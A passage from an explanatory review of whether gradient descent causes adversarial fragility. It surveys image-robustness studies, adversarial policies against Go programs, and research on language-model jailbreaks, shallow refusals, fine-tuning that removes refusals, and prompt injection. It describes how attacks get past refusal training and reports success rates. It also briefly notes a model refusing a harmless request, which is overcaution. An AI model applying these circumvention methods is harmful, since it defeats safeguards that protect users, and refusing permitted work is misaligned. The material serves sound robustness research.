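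The researchers attacked the SoftHebb network and an ordinary one with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and keeps the total change within a set budget. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to about 50% at a budget of 16/255 per pixel. SoftHebb's accuracy fell to that level only at 64/255, where the ordinary network's accuracy was zero.

This result is more convincing than the one for feedback alignment, because the attack succeeded once it was allowed to make large enough changes. The pictures that fooled SoftHebb also looked different to people. For example, the attacker had to make a 4 look like a 0. However, PGD is the only adversarial attack in the reported results, and an attack that needs no gradient might have succeeded with smaller changes.

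In control experiments, the researchers also gave a network trained by backpropagation the same kind of competition between neurons, but it remained more fragile than SoftHebb. K-means clustering and principal component analysis, which learn features without labels or gradient descent, were also less robust than SoftHebb. Avoiding gradient descent was therefore not enough to match SoftHebb's robustness. What the neurons learn may matter more, since each neuron in Li and colleagues' robust network also learned one cluster centre, and that network was trained by gradient descent.

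### Partial replacements

Other experiments can't isolate the effect of the learning method because they change too much at once or attack the wrong target. Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, used a brain-inspired network to clean up altered pictures before an ordinary network classified them. On MNIST, the ordinary network then correctly classified 81% of the examples that had fooled it. But the attacker had targeted only the ordinary network, and someone who knew about the clean-up step could have attacked both together.

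Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained a network one layer at a time. Each layer had its own error measure, which controlled the distance between classes relative to the spread within each class. The network withstood a one-step gradient attack better than one trained by backpropagation. The error measure and the training procedure both changed, so either could explain the improvement.

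### Accuracy without ordinary gradients

A less accurate model can be more robust for uninteresting reasons, as with a network that calls every picture a cat. The replacement methods mostly keep up with gradient descent on easy tasks or small networks:

| Method | Accuracy compared with gradient descent | Result of attacks that need no gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | CIFAR-10: 70% against 90%. ImageNet: 15% against 70% | No advantage under Square, some when few pixels change |
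| Feedback that copies the signs of the forward weights | CIFAR-10: 89% against 90%. ImageNet: 65% against 70% | No advantage under Square, some when few pixels change |
| 0-1 loss, two layers | CIFAR-10: 46% against 47%, with 32 models voting | About twice the change needed, on four pictures |
| SoftHebb | MNIST: 97.8% against 98.7%. CIFAR-10: about 50% | None reported |

The CIFAR-10 figures for feedback come from ResNet-20 with the Adam optimiser. Those for the 0-1 loss come from a much smaller network, which is why even gradient descent reaches only 47% there. Feedback that copies signs comes closest to ordinary training at scale, but it is also the method most similar to gradient descent. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout tested accuracy on ImageNet but attacked only the CIFAR-10 networks.

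### Adversarial training

Developers can also keep gradient descent and change what it minimises. Adversarial training works in three steps:

1. It takes a batch of training examples.
2. It runs an attack on the current model to find changes, within the budget, that raise the loss as much as possible.
3. It updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples.

With a ten-step attack, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

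In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested WideResNet-34-10, a network with 48 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. After adversarial training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the network correctly classified 80% of unaltered pictures and 44% under attack. With Muon, the figures were 83% and 47%. The best method that Yang and colleagues tested in 2020 did better under attack, classifying 52% correctly against a ten-step attack. Adversarial training considerably reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The much smaller ResNet-20 reached 91% with ordinary training in Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout's experiments.

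The repair also gives little protection against other kinds of attack. Yan and colleagues tried one on the SGD-trained WideResNet that limited the total change across all pixels to 12 but let any one pixel change a lot, and accuracy fell to 8%. When they trained the network against both kinds of attack, it correctly classified 38% of pictures whichever one they used, but its accuracy under the original attack had previously been 44%.

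Longer training can make a model more fragile again. The same network's accuracy under attack fell seven percentage points between its best point and the end of training, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose. Developers therefore often stop training early. On this task, the same method and data can produce a more or less fragile model depending on when training ends.

Adversarial training can also help models trained without gradient descent. In *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* (2020), Xue and colleagues found that it significantly improved their linear 0-1 classifier without reducing its ordinary accuracy. At least part of the benefit therefore comes from the training examples, regardless of the rule that updates the weights.

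Adding a penalty to the error measure can also make a gradient-trained model more robust. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) describes an image classifier trained with a penalty on large gradients with respect to the input. The classifier kept an accuracy of 51.6% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Masked gradients are an unlikely explanation, because accuracy was 64% on adversarial examples made against another model and only 54% under the same attack made directly.

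### A guaranteed safe distance

A model that survives known attacks may still fail against a better one, so some researchers look for a guarantee. One approach limits how much each layer of a network can stretch a change in its input. If ten layers can each double a change, the network can magnify it up to 1,024 times. For a label that leads by a score of 5, Yan and colleagues' version of the theorem then guarantees safety only against changes shorter than 5/(√2 × 1,024), or about 0.0035. If no layer stretches changes, the safe distance is about 3.5. A developer can therefore train with gradient descent and add a penalty or a limit on stretching.

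Yan and colleagues proved that Muon limits how much each layer can stretch its input when the developer also uses weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. But with the weight decay they used on CIFAR-10, the theorem allows a factor of about 2,000 per layer, which is too large for a useful guarantee.

Another approach, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ at each pixel and the winning label has probability p, no change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this limit is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Spread evenly over the 3,072 brightness values of a CIFAR-10 picture, that is about 0.01 per value, or less than three brightness steps.

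Developers usually train the classifier on noisy pictures so that it gives the same answer more often across noisy copies of a picture, and they can do this with gradient descent. Gradient descent therefore does not make fragility inevitable within the small distances that the guarantee covers. But the guarantee applies to the classifier combined with the voting procedure, and each answer requires running the model many times. Guaranteeing larger distances requires more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise.

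### SGD, AdamW and Muon

Since optimisers differ in the margins they favour, researchers can also compare them on real networks. Yan and colleagues cite earlier findings that SGD gives more robust networks than Adam or AdamW in adversarial training. Their own experiments added Muon. The table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures followed by accuracy under a per-pixel attack, at the point in training that the researchers selected for robustness:

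| Network and data | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 79%, 46% | 65%, 40% | 78%, 44% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 80%, 44% | 70%, 42% | 83%, 47% |
| ViT-L, CIFAR-10 | 70%, 34% | 17%, 13% | 60%, 32% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 56%, 22% | 42%, 8% | 48%, 19% |

AdamW has the lowest accuracy under attack in every row, but that does not always mean its models are more fragile. The AdamW model on ViT-L, the largest network, hardly learned the task, but about three-quarters of its few correct answers survived the attack, compared with about half for SGD. On the two smaller CIFAR-10 networks, between 55% and 61% of correct answers survived with all three optimisers. AdamW produced a clearly more fragile model by this measure only on ImageNet, where 18% of its correct answers survived, compared with about 40% for SGD and Muon.

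In the ImageNet comparison, SGD started with a learning rate (step size) of 1.0 and the other two optimisers with 0.0001, and Yan and colleagues warned that Muon might need more tuning. The test covered only 2,000 pictures. The choice of optimiser clearly affects the result of adversarial training, but these experiments do not separate its effect on fragility from its effect on how well the network learns.

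### A decisive experiment

To isolate the effect of the learning method, an experimenter would keep the data, architecture, starting parameters and error measure the same, and change only the rule that updates the parameters. The resulting models should have similar accuracy on unaltered inputs. The experimenter would then test each model with attacks that use its true gradient, attacks that use only its outputs, and adversarial examples made against the other models, and would repeat the comparison with several random seeds and datasets.

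The networks trained with sign-copying feedback come closest to isolating the update rule. They had the same architecture, data and error measure as the backpropagation networks and nearly the same accuracy, and they were no more robust under the Square attack. The linear 0-1 classifier was just as fragile, even though its training was much less like gradient descent. Both results suggest that replacing the update rule alone does little for robustness. SoftHebb is the best evidence that replacing it helps, but SoftHebb also changed the architecture and trained its main layer without labels.

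None of these experiments comes near the scale of current language models. The largest network in the optimiser comparison has 303 million parameters, and every version of it was trained with a gradient-based method. A direct test on a large language model would need a replacement method that can train a competitive model, and feedback alignment has already failed on ImageNet.

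## Experiments that change the data, the architecture or the random seed

Replacing gradient descent is hard on a large network, but keeping it and changing the data, the architecture or the random seed is easy. Such experiments can answer two easily confused questions: whether any weakness remains after the change, and whether it is the same weakness. If some weakness survives every change, gradient descent may still be the cause. If its form differs from model to model, an attack or repair that works on one model may not work on the next.

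### Pictures with the wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number f(x) to each picture x. If each picture has a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker changes every picture, within the budget, to make y × f(x) as low as possible.

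The cat and dog pictures with the bright corner contain both robust and non-robust features. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.05, the corner is a robust feature, because the classes differ there by 0.8. Every other pixel is useful but not robust, because the classes differ there by only 0.04 and the attacker can reverse that difference.

To find out whether real photographs contain useful but fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set:

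1. They trained an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. They chose a new class for each picture, either at random or by a fixed rule (all aeroplanes become cars, for example).
3. They altered the picture slightly, so that the network assigned it to the new class.
4. They labelled the altered picture with the new class.

To a person, the result looks like a set of wrongly labelled pictures. The researchers trained new networks on it and tested them on ordinary pictures with the correct labels:

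| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network that relied on visible shapes would do worse, because under the fixed rule it would label every aeroplane a car. The new networks must have learned the correct classes from the tiny alterations, so these alterations contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class, not just noise that disrupts one network.

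Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. For each image, they altered an unrelated one until it produced the same response in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the altered images, labelled as the images they were matched to, gave a fairly robust network. They concluded that the weakness comes from neither the type of model nor the training method.

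A later replication on CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), makes that conclusion look too strong. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 3/255, the network trained on the cleaned data kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, the network trained on the cleaned data kept 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. The cleaned data also came from an adversarially trained network, so any robustness they passed on came originally from a change in the error measure.

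Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Training with ordinary error measures produces a fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds the robust one. In that task, the data supply the fragile feature, but the error measure determines whether the classifier relies on it. The experiment with wrong labels shows that fragile features exist and that gradient-trained networks use them, but not whether a different learning method would use them too.

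### Blind spots of a single network

Some adversarial examples do not depend on features of the data. To find out how many, Crawford and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 and four copies that differed only in their random seed. They attacked the original network and measured how much each alteration changed the copies' average output. On their scale, 0 means no change, and 1 means as much change as between ordinary pictures from the two classes. They call an example an "adversarial bug" if it leaves the copies largely unaffected.

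| Budget per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Successful examples that score below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

With the smallest budget, most successful examples exploit a blind spot of one network. At 8/255, a common budget in research, nearly all successful examples also affect the copies. The shares depend on the cut-off, and lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the figure for the smallest budget to 23.1%. Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds of example.

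To check that the distinction matters for learning, they also built sets of wrongly labelled pictures as Ilyas and colleagues had, but from examples designed not to fool the copies. Networks trained on these sets scored 11.3% with random classes and 7.8% with the fixed rule, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary adversarial examples. Changes to a picture that fool only one network therefore contain almost no information about what real pictures look like.

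A developer can reduce the two kinds separately. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a variant of gradient-based training that looks for parameters whose close neighbours also give a low error. At a budget of 1/255, it cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But an attacker still had to change each pixel by an average of 0.013 to alter the features that the copies shared, the same as for an ordinary network. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

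The five networks had the same architecture, training method and data. Any of these could explain why they fail together, even though Crawford and colleagues speak of "data features".

### More features than neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, instead attribute adversarial examples to superposition, where a network's features overlap so that it can represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 40 others. If an attacker raises each of the 40 by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to the first feature, but together they add 0.4. Ordinary inputs rarely contain so many features at once, so the overlap does little harm in normal use.

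Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature appeared in the data, from every input to one input in ten. As the features became rarer, the networks packed more of them into the same 20 units and became easier to attack. Gradient descent and the architecture stayed the same, so the change in the data caused the change in vulnerability. The arrangement of the features also mattered, since vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged them in opposite pairs.

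The evidence from realistic networks is indirect. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, showed signs of less superposition than the ordinary version. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in such a network, so they could not measure how much of its fragility comes from superposition.

### Larger and better-chosen training sets

If models were fragile only because they had too little training data, those with the largest training sets should be robust. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attacks shifted colours, laid geometric patterns over images, manipulated objects, degraded image quality or replaced photographs with artistic renditions. For each attack, they recorded how many of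 a model's correct answers became errors.

On average, this share was 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in parameters. But larger models usually have larger training sets. When the researchers fitted both factors together, the share was only about 0.5 points lower for ten times the data and 12.5 points lower for ten times the parameters.

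The least vulnerable model was DINOv2-G, which has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on a curated collection of 142 million pictures. The attacks overturned 10.3% of its correct answers, about half of what the joint formula predicts for its size and data. Two models trained on roughly 155 times as much data had nearly as low a rate. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2-G's result to the careful selection of pictures. That is plausible, but its training method also differs from those of the other models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of curation.

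They found less difference between training paradigms:

| What the models learn from | Share of correct answers overturned |
|---|---|
| Pictures matched with captions | 27.9% |
| Pictures without labels | 28.4% |
| Pictures with labels | 34.3% |

The models trained on labels also tended to be smaller, which may explain their higher figure. The paper concludes that the training paradigm has a limited effect, although its abstract lists training objectives among the decisive factors.

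All these models were trained with gradient-based methods, yet the attacks changed about 10% of answers in the best case and close to 50% in the worst. The training recipe therefore matters a great deal for disturbances of this kind. The study provides little evidence about determined attackers, because none of its attacks used gradients or searched for the worst possible change.

### Networks with different designs

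Evolutionary algorithms design networks by generating many candidates, keeping the most accurate, and combining or altering them to produce the next generation. This can produce designs that no person would have come up with. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022) attacked five such networks and one designed by hand. All six correctly classified between 93% and 98% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. When the attack ran for 50 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, the accuracy of all six fell to 0.00%.

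The networks failed in different ways, though. DENSER, one of the evolved networks, mostly mistook animals for other animals and vehicles for other vehicles. The hand-designed network labelled most altered pictures "bird" or "cat". When the attack limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, DENSER still classified 18.1% of pictures correctly, while the others fell below 1%. All the attacks relied on gradients, so a different attack might have done better against DENSER. The networks also had different training set-ups, so the differences may not come from architecture.

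Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, compared four designs of neural operator, a network that predicts a whole physical field, such as the pressure throughout a heat exchanger. They trained each design on the same 1,236 simulations with the same optimiser and error measure, and each had a test error of 1.3% to 1.5%. They then used an attack that needed no gradients to replace a few of the 102 input values with others from the normal range.

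When the attack could replace three values, it changed the prediction by more than 30% in 94.5% of test cases for a design called S-DeepONet. It did so in 13% to 25% of cases for the other three designs. S-DeepONet reads the heat along the exchanger's wall as a sequence, and the last few values have an unusually strong effect on its output. In the other designs, every successful attack on a single value changed the speed or temperature of the incoming fluid. Attacks made for one design succeeded on another only 2% to 36% of the time.

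With a lower threshold of 10%, replacing three values was enough in every test case for all four designs. This may not show a universal weakness, because the researchers compared each new prediction with the old one, not with the true flow for the new inputs. The attack could lower the speed of the incoming fluid from 5 metres per second to 4.25, and an exact simulation would then give a different flow too. Some of the successes may therefore be correct predictions from a false sensor reading, which no change to the network could prevent.

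The differences between the designs are more informative. But Roy and colleagues varied the random seed only for the attack, so they cannot tell how much two networks of the same design would differ if trained with different seeds.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

In Go, an attacker can win only by making legal moves, so there is no dispute about how large a change to allow. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, using games against itself to train a network that predicts good moves and the eventual winner. It also searches through possible continuations during a game, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move.

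Wang and colleagues trained adversaries by playing them against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. The earliest adversary got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. After a simple rule was added about when KataGo may pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

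The researchers trained another adversary against KataGo with this rule. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo often predicts victory with over 99% confidence until a move or so before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest with more defensive training and a new architecture. The table shows how often ring attacks won:

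| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after defensive training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after more defensive training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

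After the nine rounds, the final version of KataGo usually beat every adversary from the earlier rounds if it searched at least a little. Tseng and colleagues then trained a fresh adversary with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Defensive training therefore made attacks take more computing power, but it did not teach the program the general idea of a ring, which human novices can learn.

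KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly (last row of the table). It reached professional strength using only its own self-play games. It was still vulnerable to rings, so the weakness does not require a convolutional network.

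The programs share a weakness against rings of stones, but the exact moves that exploit it differ. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. A human expert who had studied the adversary's games still beat Leela Zero with the same idea, and other people used it against ELF OpenGo and two more programs.

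Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never need to understand rings. They also say that deep learning in general could be the cause. Every program in these experiments used both self-play and gradient descent, so the results cannot separate their effects. A useful test would be to train a program by gradient descent against a varied population of opponents. If it handled rings well, the cause would be the games that self-play generates rather than gradient descent.

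### The same recipe with another seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of an image network that differed only in the random seed. The copies' accuracy was nearly the same on ordinary test pictures but varied much more on pixelated ones. Networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs showed a similar pattern on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

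D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification because the training data and the usual test allow several solutions, and chance helps decide between them. A developer who tests one copy therefore cannot assume that the next will fail in the same places. However, these tests used naturally difficult pictures rather than ones altered by an attacker. When attackers could change each pixel by up to 8/255, the copies that Crawford and colleagues trained shared nearly all of their weaknesses. The seed mattered mainly for the small blind spots that attackers could reach with changes of up to 1/255.

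Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security Relevance of Initial Weights in Deep Neural Networks*, considered an attacker who rearranges a network's random starting weights before training. The values stay the same, so their average and spread look normal. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, a rearrangement could limit the trained network's accuracy to about 50%, compared with over 90% otherwise. The owner can fix this by retraining from untampered weights, without changing the training method.

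### Tokens that a language model has hardly seen

Language models have a flaw that comes from a mismatch between the text used to choose their vocabulary and the text used to train them. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and has a separate list of parameters for each token. Developers choose the vocabulary with a program called a tokenizer, often using a different collection of text from the training data. A username that appears thousands of times in the first collection may get its own token but hardly appear in the second.

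If a token never appears in the training text, its input parameters have no effect on the error, so their gradient is zero. They stay close to their random starting values, apart from any weight decay. When a user types the token, the model receives an input it was never trained on. It may be unable to repeat the token, or may produce something unrelated.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for under-trained tokens by looking for unusual parameters and then testing whether the models could repeat the tokens they flagged. They found under-trained tokens in a wide range of models, but which tokens were affected depended on the tokenizer and the training text. Gradient descent leaves the parameters for unused tokens untrained, but any other method that learns only from examples would also learn nothing about those tokens. A developer can remove the unused tokens, or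 build the vocabulary from the text the model will be trained on, while still using gradient descent.

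## Experiments on the training of language models

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own data and measure of error. Vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injection could come from any of these stages, or from the way the model receives its input. Every stage uses gradient descent, so comparing the stages can show only whether a weakness goes away when developers change the data, the error measure or the input format.

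### From predicting text to refusing requests

During pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text. Its error is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A p of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a p of 0.01 gives 4.6. A higher p gives a lower error, whether the text is a cake recipe or instructions for a weapon.

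Fine-tuning then trains the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer applies the same error measure to example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

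### Competing objectives and narrow refusal training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early two-part explanation of jailbreaks. They call one part competing objectives. Developers train a model to produce likely text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these aims can conflict. The error measure for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, combined a score for good answers with terms for staying close to the pre-trained model and for predicting ordinary text. An attacker can phrase a harmful request so that a refusal would do badly on those other terms.

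The other part is mismatched generalisation, which means that refusal training covers far less than pre-training does. During pre-training, a model may learn to process requests in forms that never occur in its refusal training. It can then carry out harmful requests written in those forms.

The researchers tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests based on the two companies' own safety tests. When asked directly, GPT-4 complied with one request and Claude with none. But for every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. When one attack added instructions that conflicted with refusing, GPT-4 complied with 25% of the requests. When the researchers reversed those instructions, it complied with none, so the conflict mattered, not just the prompt's unusual form.

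Greater ability sometimes made a model easier to attack. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode requests in an obscure encoding, while GPT-4 decoded them and complied with 34% of them. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not fix these vulnerabilities on their own. Training against particular attacks also had limits. Claude resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but it also refused a harmless request in the same form, and other attacks still worked.

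If competing objectives cause jailbreaks, the flaw is in the error measure, and any method that minimised the same mixture of terms would have the same conflict, whether or not it used gradients. Mismatched generalisation is mainly a gap in the data, but gradient descent's implicit bias could contribute by helping determine how a model treats requests unlike those in its refusal training.

The account is better established as a description of the failures than as their cause. Wei and colleagues could not examine how the companies had trained their models, so they could confirm it only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the account a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for the failures were not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched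 generalisation, based on attacks that a model resists individually but not in combination. The role of competing objectives is harder to test because it can explain any result afterwards. For example, if a model complied, that can be explained by saying its other objectives outweighed safety.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training was flawed because it mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's answers. On 330 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96% of the time. The pre-trained version, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers made it begin with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to as little as 2%, because the model had already learned in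 pre-training how a refusal continues.

To locate the effect of refusal training, the researchers took a harmful answer to each request and compared the two versions of the model token by token. At each position they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

Σ p × log(p/q)

Here p is the refusal-trained model's probability for a possible next token, q is the pre-trained model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. If the refusal-trained model gives a refusal token a probability of 99%, the pre-trained model gives it 10%, and all other tokens are treated as one, the divergence is about 2.2. In the experiment, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens of the answer than for later ones.

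A model can pass ordinary tests even if refusal training changes only how its answers begin. Suppose the pre-trained model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and always finishes it. If refusal training reduces that probability to 0.001, harmful answers become 500 times rarer, but the model still finishes every one it starts. An attacker who gets the model past the opening therefore meets little further resistance.

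Qi and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on answers that begin harmfully and break off into a refusal. The new objective was to minimise

0.2 × average of −log P(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of a harmful answer) + 0.8 × average of −log P(usual answer | harmless request)

Half the time k was 0, as in ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term kept the model's answers to harmless requests much the same. Only 256 harmful requests were needed. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training:

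| Kind of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The answer already contains 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| The answer already contains 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| A program searches for text to add to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The attacker changes how the model picks its tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general quality hardly changed. An automatic judge preferred its answers to those of an older model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

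This experiment directly tests whether changing the training recipe removes a flaw, and for shallow refusals it largely does. The researchers repaired a single trained model with gradient descent and the usual −log(p) error. They mainly changed the examples, using answers that turn from helping to refusing, so the evidence points to the data as the source of the flaw. Ordinary training data lack such examples because people who write sample answers do not start by helping and then refuse. Reinforcement learning does not fill this gap, because a model that already opens with a refusal rarely generates a harmful opening and so is rarely penalized for what would follow.

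Two later papers give gradients a larger role. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the vulnerability to the token-by-token error that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO share, because early tokens produce stronger gradients. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar imbalance from the pre-trained model's predictions. For example, that model might give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and, once that word is there, each later word 0.95. The error is then 3.0 on the first word and 0.05 on each later word, so nearly all the learning happens at the start.

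Gradient descent is part of this mechanism, but any method that stopped once the error was low would also leave the model's predictions for later tokens unchanged. The repair works because it puts the refusal after a harmful opening, where the pre-trained model gives refusals a low probability, so the error and the gradient are large there too.

Other changes to safety training also strengthen refusals later in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes safety training in ordered stages, which suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100 of an answer. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal activity at certain marker tokens distinguishes harmful answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. The model therefore already has a signal that the answer is harmful, but that signal does not reliably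 lead to a refusal.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as having shallow refusals and proposes training a model to assess a conversation before it commits to a decision.

Deeper refusals also do not stop jailbreaks in general. The attacks in the table all work by getting past the opening, so this repair should stop them in particular, but one still succeeded on 18% of requests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested Circuit Breakers, another training-based defence, with a program that improved its attacks through trial and error. The program succeeded on every request in the test.

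Further fine-tuning can undo refusals as well. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the first few tokens changed most. To slow those changes, the researchers used an objective that multiplies the gradient at each position by

w = 2/(1 + (p_new/p_old)^β)

where p_old and p_new are the token's probabilities before and during fine-tuning. The weight w starts at 1. If a token becomes 100 times more likely, a β of 2, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, cuts the weight to 0.0002. For tokens after the fifth they used a β of 0.1, which leaves it at 0.77.

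After complete fine-tuning on the harmful examples, 4.6% of answers were harmful under the modified objective, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary one. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this protection. It does not help with a model that anyone can download, because the attacker then chooses the objective.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Better refusals would not solve prompt injection, because an injected instruction may be harmless in itself and wrong to follow only because of who wrote it. But a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any web pages or emails as one sequence of tokens.

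For this reason, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* warns against comparing prompt injection with an older attack on databases. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the article, which the Centre published in December 2025. Many websites use databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type something that the database will execute. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never executes it.

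A language model does not separate instructions from data, because all it does internally is predict the next token. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that someone with few permissions can trick into using its own, greater permissions. The article recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software. For example, a system processing a stranger's email should have only the stranger's permissions.

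Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to prove that such a limit exists. Suppose someone has to tell from a model's internal representation of a piece of text whether the text came from a trusted source, and trusted and untrusted text are equally common. The lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted text. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even the best method for telling the two apart is wrong 1% of the time.

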